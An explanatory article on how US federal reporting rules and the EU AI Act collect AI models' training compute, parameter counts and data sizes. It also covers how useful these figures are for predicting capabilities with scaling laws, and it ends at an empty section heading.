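# What EU and US rules ask about an AI model's training compute, parameters and data

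## What a threshold needs and what a capability prediction needs

Since 2023, EU and US rules have required developers of large AI models to report or document facts about how they train them. The first was a US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, followed by the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's transparency law for frontier models and other US rules. Three quantities recur in these rules: the amount of computation used to train a model, the number of its parameters, and the data. Lawmakers use computation mainly to set a threshold above which extra duties apply (10^25 operations in the EU, 10^26 in California). Researchers use all three quantities for the harder task of estimating how well a model will perform before anyone has tested it. A rule can collect enough information to apply the threshold but too little for a regulator to make that estimate.

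### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers; a large model has billions of them. During training, the developer's software runs text through the model, compares the probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

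A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider and includes "any mathematical operation or assignment" with floating-point numbers, the format computers usually use to store fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which is different from the FLOP per second that chip makers quote as a measure of speed.

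Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived a shortcut for the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, so another four. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, this gives:

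C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula to give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on any one token, N in the shortcut has to be the number of active parameters, not the total. The shortcut also leaves out a usually small amount of computation that grows with the length of the texts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. The shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about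 6%.

### One number and a comparison

To apply a compute threshold, a regulator needs to know whether the model's training compute, C, exceeds the legal limit. An error in C matters only close to that limit. For example, a developer that estimates 3 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 4 × 10^25 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 either way.

The European Commission uses training compute because, it argues, compute combines model size and data size in a single figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. It concedes that this figure is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". But an imperfect proxy can still sort models well enough for a first pass. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will cross the various legal limits, also treats thresholds as an initial filter that selects models for closer scrutiny. Testing the selected models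 then shows what they can do.

A capability prediction uses facts about a model's training to estimate how it will perform on stated tasks. It requires a description of the training run and a formula, fitted to other models' results, that turns the description into an expected result. It also requires an error range, so that a regulator can judge how reliable the prediction is.

### The scaling law

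The best-known fitted relation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters and on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the final loss of each. Loss measures the model's error at guessing the next token. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so lower is better, and a loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the right token. Hoffmann and colleagues then described all these results with one formula:

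L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text often has several plausible next words. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as parameters and data increase. With α near 0.35, ten times as many parameters cut A/N^α to about 45% of what it was.

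The constants printed in the original paper are wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) worked without the original data, recovering 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart. The printed constants fitted those points badly. One cause was that the original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by roughly 13% for a model with 100 billion training tokens. The other was that the fitting procedure stopped before it reached the best values, as the original authors later confirmed.

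| Constant | What it governs | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | loss that no model can remove | 1.69 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | size of the parameter penalty | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | size of the data penalty | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | how fast more parameters help | 0.34 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
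| β | how fast more data help | 0.28 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The original constants implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained their main model, Chinchilla, on 20, in line with their two other methods of analysis. The refitted constants imply about 20, which removes the inconsistency. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts the correction and finds the practical advice sound.

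For the small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the refitted law predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 = 2.53. If the developer instead used the same 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens, the parameter penalty would fall to 0.221, the data penalty would rise to 0.591, and the predicted loss would be 2.63. A model with 700 million parameters trained on 14 billion tokens would reach that same predicted loss with half the compute. A regulator could distinguish the first two models from N and D, but not from C alone.

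Developers vary the split between parameters and training tokens widely. One model in the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter, which is three thousand times Chinchilla's ratio. Developers accept such a split because a small model is cheaper to run.

A regulator also cannot apply the constants in the table to every model, because they describe one family of models trained on one body of text. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some constants in their earlier version of the law depend on the vocabulary and on how the developer splits text into tokens, and so have no fundamental meaning. To get a usable forecast, a developer trains a series of small models with its current method and data and fits the law again.

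Even then the forecast can be imprecise. Frontier models are far larger than the test models, so the forecaster has to extend the curve well beyond the data, and many different curves fit the same points almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published series of training runs, fitted the formula in the standard way, and then searched for alternative constants that fitted at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute in each series. The alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the series. More thorough fitting narrows the spread somewhat but doesn't remove it. A single predicted number doesn't show this spread, which is the practical argument for asking a developer for a range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic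 System* (2026) also tested the formula. The formula described Hoffmann and colleagues' own data well as a whole, but its predictions for larger, held-back runs grew worse as the gap in compute widened.

### From loss to tasks

Even if the predicted loss is right, it only measures how well a model guesses the next token, averaged over a lot of ordinary text. A regulator wants to know whether the model can, for example, find security flaws in software. There is no fixed conversion from loss to that kind of ability, so forecasters need a second relation, from loss to the score on a given task. They often use an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing, rises, and flattens near a ceiling. As *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, this assumes that the average loss contains all the information that matters for every task.

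The second relation, from loss to task score, can be very regular under favourable conditions, but such conditions are uncommon. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of 14 to 600 million parameters were trained with two ways of stretching a limited supply of text, and on every task their scores followed a single curve against loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend, or got worse as the loss improved. The same task could also behave smoothly in one research group's set-up and irregularly in another's. The tasks and models in that study are small by the standards of 2026, so the 39% should not be applied to current systems. The dependence on set-up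 is more likely to hold for them, and it is a bigger problem for a regulator, who would be comparing models from several developers.

Part of the trouble is that task scores also depend on aspects of training that neither N nor D measures, such as the mix of data and the settings of the training procedure. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares models trained with equal compute on different mixtures of text, which scored differently on the same tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varies only weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters close to zero. Two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model finished with slightly worse losses than a third (2.62 and 2.71 against 2.61) but did noticeably better after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

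Fine-tuning can also change a model's capabilities a great deal with very little compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. That addition is smaller than the rounding error in an estimate made with the 6ND formula.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit task scores directly to training compute (C). They argue that predicting loss first, and then scores from loss, compounds the errors of two fits. Their law is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the share of correct answers. It holds for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and A and α take different values for each benchmark (a standard set of test questions). On their own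 models, up to 17 billion parameters, it worked better than the two-step method. This is useful for forecasting within one company, but a regulator with a single declared value of C cannot fit the constants, which came from 130 training runs by the same team, with known data and known scores.

### A checklist for the rules

Six points follow for judging what a rule or form collects.

1. Inputs for the scaling law: whether the developer gives parameters and training tokens as separate figures, with active parameters where they differ from the total, or only the training compute.
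2. Method and data quality: whether the fields cover the mixture and filtering of the data, and the fine-tuning and other training that came after the main run, in enough detail to tell apart two models with equal N and D.
3. Results of reference models: whether the regulator gets losses and task scores for smaller or earlier models that the same developer trained in a similar way. Without them it has to borrow constants from somebody else's models.
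4. Precision: how exact each figure has to be. In the small example above, a 30% increase in compute, spread evenly over parameters and tokens, lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.03, while the lopsided split raised it by 0.10. A token count that could be off by a factor of ten changes the data penalty by a factor of 2.3.
5. Timing: whether the facts arrive before training, after it or after release. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the developer commits its compute, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. A forecast is worth most at the first of these dates, when there is no model to test.
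6. Recipient: whether the facts go to the public, to a regulator as a matter of course, to a regulator only on request, or to business customers. Developers may regard architecture and dataset size as trade secrets, so the most useful figures for a forecast are also the ones they have most reason to keep in a file until someone asks.

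## The 2023 US executive order and its federal reports

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, on subjects from housing to biological weapons, and its section 4.2 created reporting duties for developers of the largest AI models. An executive order can only use powers the president already has, so for section 4.2 the White House used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that allows the president to collect information from private companies for national defence.

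### What section 4.2 required

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

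A developer can't be sure whether a model meets the last part of that definition until the model has been trained and tested. Training compute is easier to establish in advance, and the order applied the duties above fixed compute thresholds until the Secretary defined other technical conditions. The main threshold was 10^26 integer (whole-number) or floating-point operations, which California later reused in its own law. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. These models are generally much smaller than language models, so the main threshold would have missed them.

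Companies above a threshold had to report their current and planned training activities, including how they protected the training process against attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters, which let anyone who obtains them run the model) and how they kept the weights secure. The third requirement was to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the companies had done in response. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write guidance for such tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

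The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. It defined such a cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days, though real training runs take longer because chips don't sustain their theoretical maximum. Total computing power is the only quantity the order required these companies to report, and it doesn't show how much of a cluster's capacity went into any one model.

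The order also required the Secretary to propose rules for US cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models. The companies would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. From those two items alone, the government would learn that someone had crossed a threshold, but nothing else about the model.

### The survey of January 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls and surveys defence-related industries. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that developers now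 had to report vital information to the Commerce Department, "especially AI safety test results". The survey's date became public only in September, in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development*, the January announcement had apparently referred to this survey.

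The bureau has not published the questionnaire, the names of the companies that answered or how many there were. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence. The fullest official account of the answers is a sentence in the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024). It reports that companies had told the Commerce Department about the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters.

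Some of the survey's questions can be inferred from *RIN 0694-AJ55, Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body, that suggested changes to the survey. SIIA criticised the choice of benchmarks "collected to assess general performance" as imperfect and open to gaming, and wanted better-targeted questions on tests for dangerous capabilities. It also thought the questions gave outside evaluators too large a role in release decisions and put too much weight on whether a company would "pause" development.

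So the survey probably collected scores on standard benchmarks as well as safety results. To use those scores, a forecaster would also need each model's parameter count and number of training tokens, and nothing in SIIA's comment indicates that the bureau asked for them. The comment discusses training compute only as a way to decide which models are in scope. SIIA noted that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had agreed since the survey on proposed principles for calculating compute, and it urged the bureau to adopt them.

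### The proposed rule of September 2024

The order required information "on an ongoing basis", but the January survey was done only once. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore proposed a permanent reporting system on 9 September 2024. In its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the bureau calls the January exercise a "pilot survey". The Federal Register published the full text of the proposal two days later.

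Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring or building a large cluster, or if it planned to do either within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to reply to any request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the bureau.

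Suppose a developer planned in spring to start a large training run on 1 September. It would have to notify the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau sent its questions promptly, it would have the answers before the end of May, about three months before training began, when a forecast is most useful. The EU's rules can also require notice before training.

The proposal raised the network speed in the order's definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. It left the biological models, with their 10^23 threshold, to a separate survey.

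The bureau also specified that a multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, counts as two operations, as it does in the 6ND formula. Multiply-accumulates make up most of the arithmetic in training, and chips often do each one in a single step, so a developer could plausibly count it as one operation. The choice can decide whether a model is covered. A model with 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations by the bureau's count, which is above the threshold. If the developer counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation, it would get 6 × 10^25 and send no notice.

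The proposal defined training broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This expressly included fine-tuning, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. But the proposal contained no instruction for adding up the operations used in separate stages. It applied to a "training run" above 10^26 operations, whereas the order had applied to any model trained with more than that amount in total. A developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and later 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning could have argued that it had nothing to report, because only the total was above the threshold.

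The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology companies, exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters in 2024. It also said that the order's compute threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

### What the bureau would have learned

The proposed text had no regular reporting field for the amount of training compute or the number of parameters or training tokens. It used compute and parameters only to determine who and what it covered.

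| Fact about a model | Where it appears in the proposed rule | Had the bureau to ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | as the trigger for a notice: more than 10^26 operations | no, a notice would show only that a run was above 10^26 |
| Parameters | in the definition of a dual-use foundation model: at least tens of billions | no |
| Training tokens | nowhere | no |
| Kind of training data | in the same definition: "broad data" | no |
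| Current and planned training activities, and their security | first required topic | yes |
| Ownership, possession and security of the weights | second required topic | yes |
| Red-team results and the measures taken in response | third required topic | yes |
| Other information on safety, reliability or national security risks | fourth required topic | yes, but the content was left open |

The bureau could still have obtained the missing figures. Its questions had to address the four topics but "may not be limited to" them, and a question about parameters and tokens would fit under planned training activities. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, describes this power as extremely broad and notes that a company that refused to answer could face civil and criminal penalties.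 But the officials who wrote the questions were free to leave out the token count, or to ask one company for it and not another, and a forecaster needs the same figures from every developer.

Red-team results were the only kind of evidence about capabilities that the bureau was required to request. For a finished model they are better than a forecast, because they come from testing the model itself, but they would not yet exist when a developer gave early notice of a planned run. Their value also depends on how the developer reports them. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), a comment for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, warned that companies usually report average results, which can hide the rare case in which a model gives a tester real help with a weapon. The comment asked for the raw data, including results that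 the testers had set aside as anomalies, and for anonymous profiles of the testers, because tests by non-experts may give false reassurance. It also asked for capability metrics and details of the hardware behind each training run. It went further than most, but none of its five recommendations concerned parameter or token counts.

### The stated purpose

The bureau justified the proposal by citing the needs of the defence industrial base, the companies that supply goods and services for national defence. It expected AI models to become part of military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity software. The bureau argued that the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were building such models, to decide whether to stimulate their development. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone,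 and whether the developers could protect them against theft and manipulation. Finally, it wanted to prepare because adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, had described the aim differently in an interview that SecurityWeek carried in January 2024, saying the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The defence argument matched the law the bureau relied on, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defence. That argument also helps to explain the choice of topics, since a department that wants to know who is building large models, and whether it can trust them, will ask first about plans, security and test results. It has less use for the figures a researcher would use to predict a benchmark score.

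### Objections and replies

Industry groups complained most about the workload. The bureau had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or 333 hours each if there are 15 companies. That is the minimum per company, since each share would be larger if there were fewer companies, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it the bureau's maximum. Both the Chamber and SIIA said their members found the estimate too low. A report would need input from the teams that run the computers, test the models, forecast demand for computing and handle legal matters. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and SIIA wanted them once or twice a year.

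The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) defended the quarterly schedule, arguing that reporting would cost little compared with developing a large model. That seems right for the companies in question, all of which the bureau itself described as well resourced. Others thought quarterly reports were too infrequent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* noted that a sudden breakthrough could fall between two reports and proposed extra reports on request. Chaudhry wanted companies to report unforeseen capabilities within a week of discovering them.

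Critics and supporters of the proposal largely agreed that its questions were vague. The Chamber said it was too unspecific for companies to implement, and the Center for AI Policy, which backed it, asked the bureau to state which information it required. According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. If the bureau had followed this advice, the final rule might have contained the list of fields that the proposal lacked. SIIA partly disagreed and asked for fewer data points and more open-ended answers, arguing that safety practices were still changing.

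The proposal relied on email, which made confidentiality a greater concern. SIIA objected that sending an encrypted attachment and then its password in a second email gives no protection if an attacker has access to the inbox. The Center for AI Policy suggested using an encrypted file-sharing platform instead. Developers would have had the same concern about parameter and token counts.

Omaar (2024) also criticized the threshold itself. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar argued that a compute threshold may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The Center for AI Policy defended compute as an interim threshold that would evolve, and the order did tell the Secretary to update the thresholds regularly. But even an updated threshold may miss high-performing models, because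 two models with equal compute can still differ in ability. Chaudhry, who supported the rule, also observed that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less hardware. The objection about open-source projects is less convincing, at least for 2024, when hardly any model had reached 10^26 operations.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, raised the most basic objection, that the proposal abused emergency powers. It argued that AI was not an emergency and that the Defense Production Act did not authorise the government to demand reports from AI developers indefinitely. Bullock replied that section 705 lets the president obtain whatever information is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act, and that nothing in the Act limits surveys to a single occasion or to military production. The Act's definition of national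 defence includes homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

Bullock conceded that continuous reporting was new. Earlier surveys under section 705 had usually been one-off studies of a single industry, including one of the AI industry in 1994. Bullock's argument is still the stronger one on the wording of the Act. Bullock also noted that the leading AI developers, the companies most likely to sue, did not object in their comments to mandatory reporting itself. Anthropic, for example, asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer and better security.

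The reporting duties were weaker politically than legally, because Congress had never voted for these particular duties and a new president could end them without its approval. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Bullock expected the reports to continue unless the next administration changed course.

### Rescission

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Executive Order 14110 along with other orders and actions of the previous administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Secretary of Commerce was then no longer instructed to require reports from AI developers.

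The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. By December, the law firm Covington & Burling thought the incoming administration would probably halt the work. The bureau never issued a final rule, so the proposal has no force and companies never had to send the first quarterly notice. It is not clear whether the bureau formally withdrew the proposal.

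The Bureau of Industry and Security can still run surveys after the rescission, because it holds that power under the Defense Production Act through a 2012 order. It has since surveyed other industries, and its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 describes new surveys of munitions suppliers and of chemical companies that make ingredients for medicines, but none of AI developers. Any figures the AI companies gave in early 2024 describe their models and plans at that time, and the bureau has announced no second survey to update them.

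## The EU AI Act's documentation duties and the Model Documentation Form

The EU's documentation duties are in a statute, the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. The US proposal left the Bureau of Industry and Security to decide whether to request parameter and token counts, but the AI Act requires providers to document the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, among other facts. A provider is a company or other body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Most of these figures stay in the provider's files until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers, requests them.

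### Article 53 and its two annexes

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four duties, which apply even if a model is below the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

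Annex XI sets the minimum content of the documentation for authorities. Its section 1 covers every provider that has to keep such documentation. In the copy on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, the relevant entries are short:

- on parameters, "the architecture and number of parameters";
- on data, "the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics", along with the type and origin of the data and how the provider cleaned and filtered them;
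- on compute, "the computational resources used to train the model", with the number of floating-point operations as an example, and the training time.

Section 1 also covers energy consumption, the design of the training process and the reasons for the main design choices. Section 2, which adds evaluation results, applies only to models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most advanced models.

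Annex XII sets the minimum information that companies building on the model must receive. It repeats the phrase about architecture and number of parameters, as the European Commission's *Annex XII* page shows, and includes the type, origin and curation of the data. It omits the number of data points and the computational resources, so these companies learn roughly how big the model is but not how much training went into it.

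Neither annex defines a data point, distinguishes total from active parameters or specifies how precise a figure must be. Article 53 allows the Commission to settle part of this through delegated acts (secondary legislation) on how to measure compute and energy. So far, the practical detail comes from a voluntary code.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency Chapter contains the Model Documentation Form, a template that lists the information required by the two annexes as individual fields. A company that signs the chapter commits to having at least this information on file when it places a model on the market, though it can use a different layout.

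The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta isn't among them, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that haven't signed the Transparency Chapter aren't bound by the form's rules on precision, but they still have to meet the annexes' requirements and persuade the Commission that they do so by other "adequate means".

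Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a company more legal certainty, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This could matter for parameters, because both annexes refer to the "number" of parameters, whereas the form gives national authorities and downstream companies only a range, which is a loose reading of the word.

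### What each recipient sees

The form has three groups of recipients. The AI Office supervises the models. National competent authorities supervise AI systems in each member state, including high-risk ones such as software that screens job applicants, and may need to know about the model a system is built on. Downstream companies integrate the model into their own products.

The table gives the main technical fields of the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. The word counts are recommended lengths.

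| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | number, to two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Architecture | 20 words | 20 words | 20 words |
| Design of the model | 100 words | 100 words | nothing |
| Earlier models it modifies | names and versions | names and versions | names and versions |
| Training process | 400 words | 400 words | nothing |
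| Reasons for design choices | 200 words | 200 words | nothing |
| Type and origin of data | tick boxes | tick boxes | tick boxes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | 300 words | 300 words | nothing |
| Number of data points | two significant figures | one significant figure | nothing |
| Scope and main characteristics of data | 200 words | 200 words | nothing |
| Data curation | 300 words | 300 words | 300 words |
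| Checks for unsuitable data sources | 400 words | 400 words | nothing |
| Checks for bias in data | 200 words | 200 words | nothing |
| Training time | wall-clock days and hardware days, to one significant figure | one of four ranges | nothing |
| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| How the provider measured compute | description | description | nothing |
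| Energy used for training | megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | nothing |
| Compute used for inference on a sample task | two significant figures | two significant figures | nothing |

The remaining fields cover matters such as names, release dates, licences, intended uses, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the same pattern across Article 53 as a whole, with more sensitive information going to a narrower audience under stricter confidentiality. It connects this pattern to the EU's principles of transparency and proportionality. Proportionality explains the coarser figures fairly well, since an official checking a recruitment tool has little use for the second significant digit of a FLOP count.

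### The figures for parameters, data and compute

Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by at most 5%, so the AI Office's figures for total parameters, data points and compute are about as exact as the underlying estimates. A provider can measure or estimate its compute, and must describe its method. The Commission's separate guidelines set out what compute the provider must count toward the threshold.

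National authorities receive much less detail. The form's parameter ranges run from 1 to 500 million up to "more than 1 trillion", and one of the wider ranges covers 100 to 500 billion. The compute figure for national authorities is only a power of ten, such as 10^24, and the form has no instruction on whether to round to the nearest power or round down. If a provider rounds to the nearest power, 10^25 could mean anything from about 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25, so a national authority could not tell from that entry whether the model was above the EU's threshold.

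In the AI Office's version of the form, the provider reports training time in both wall-clock days and hardware days. Wall-clock days are the calendar days that training took, 90 in the form's example. A hardware day is one chip running for one day, so a thousand chips running for 90 days make 90,000 hardware days. The provider lists hardware days separately for each type of chip. The form's example has 400,000 on Nvidia's A100 and 200,000 on the newer H100.

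The AI Office can use hardware days to check the declared compute. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so 400,000 hardware days on A100s can provide at most about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that declared more than this would have made a mistake, unless it had used a lower-precision format. The check is rough, because real training runs achieve only part of the maximum speed and rounding to one significant figure can shift the number of hardware days by up to a third.

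The number of data points has a looser definition. The provider gives the sizes of the training, testing and validation data and chooses the unit, which can be tokens, documents, images, or hours or frames of video. Most language model developers know their token counts and would probably use them. But a provider that counted documents would also comply, and a regulator would then need the average document length to use the figure in a scaling law.

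### The written descriptions

The form's architecture field has room for about 20 words and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example. A provider could state there that its model is a mixture-of-experts transformer with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of which are used for each token. The field's instructions don't require that much detail, and the 100-word field on the model's design covers only "key design specifications".

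The training-process field is more informative. In 400 words, the provider describes the main stages, the methods, the assumptions and what the training optimises. The form's sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word in one pass through a large body of text, then makes ten passes through a set of human preferences. A provider that followed this example would reveal how many times it had repeated its data, but it could instead describe its methods in general terms and leave out those numbers.

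The form allots 300 words to how the provider obtained and selected its data, including any models it used to generate synthetic text, and 200 words to the data's subject areas, languages and geography. Another 300 words cover curation steps, such as removing advertisements, splitting text into tokens and creating variants of a text by translating it into another language and back. Downstream companies also see the curation field.

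These fields require only general descriptions, not percentages. Two developers could both write "web text, books and source code in many languages" even if source code made up 5% of one's training text and 30% of the other's. Their models would probably differ in programming ability, and a reader might not be able to tell why from the forms.

A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become a provider itself has to document only the modification. The form includes the original model's name, but the AI Office may need both providers' documents to reconstruct how the modified model was made.

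### Inference compute and energy

Annex XI requires providers to document a model's energy consumption, including the energy used in inference, which is the use of the finished model to produce answers. Inference energy depends on the data centre and equipment as well as the model, so the form instead requires the number of operations the model needs for a sample task. The provider chooses the task, for example generating 100,000 tokens, and describes the hardware it used for the measurement.

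This field can reveal the number of active parameters. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, the same two that 6ND counts for the forward pass. A model with 40 billion active parameters would therefore need about 2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. The AI Office could divide 8 × 10^15 by 200,000 to get 40 billion.

The result is approximate, because the shortcut omits the extra computation for long texts and a sample task may involve processing a long prompt as well as generating text. A provider that estimated its figure from the maximum speed of its chips would overstate the operations, since chips usually sit partly idle while a model generates text. The calculation works best when the provider counts the arithmetic directly and uses a short, simple task. Since each provider picks its own task, the AI Office must work out the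 number of operations per token before it can compare two models' figures.

National authorities also receive the inference figure to two significant figures. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so its active and total parameter counts are the same. An authority could therefore use the inference figure to estimate a dense model's total parameter count fairly closely, even though the form gives authorities only a range for that count.

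Providers report the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. They can enter "N/A" if a cloud company or chip supplier has not given them the data for an estimate, but they must then explain what is missing. If the provider measured the energy, the AI Office can use the figure as another rough check on compute. A provider may instead calculate energy from the compute figure, but then any error in that figure carries over to the energy figure.

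### Numbers that the form leaves out

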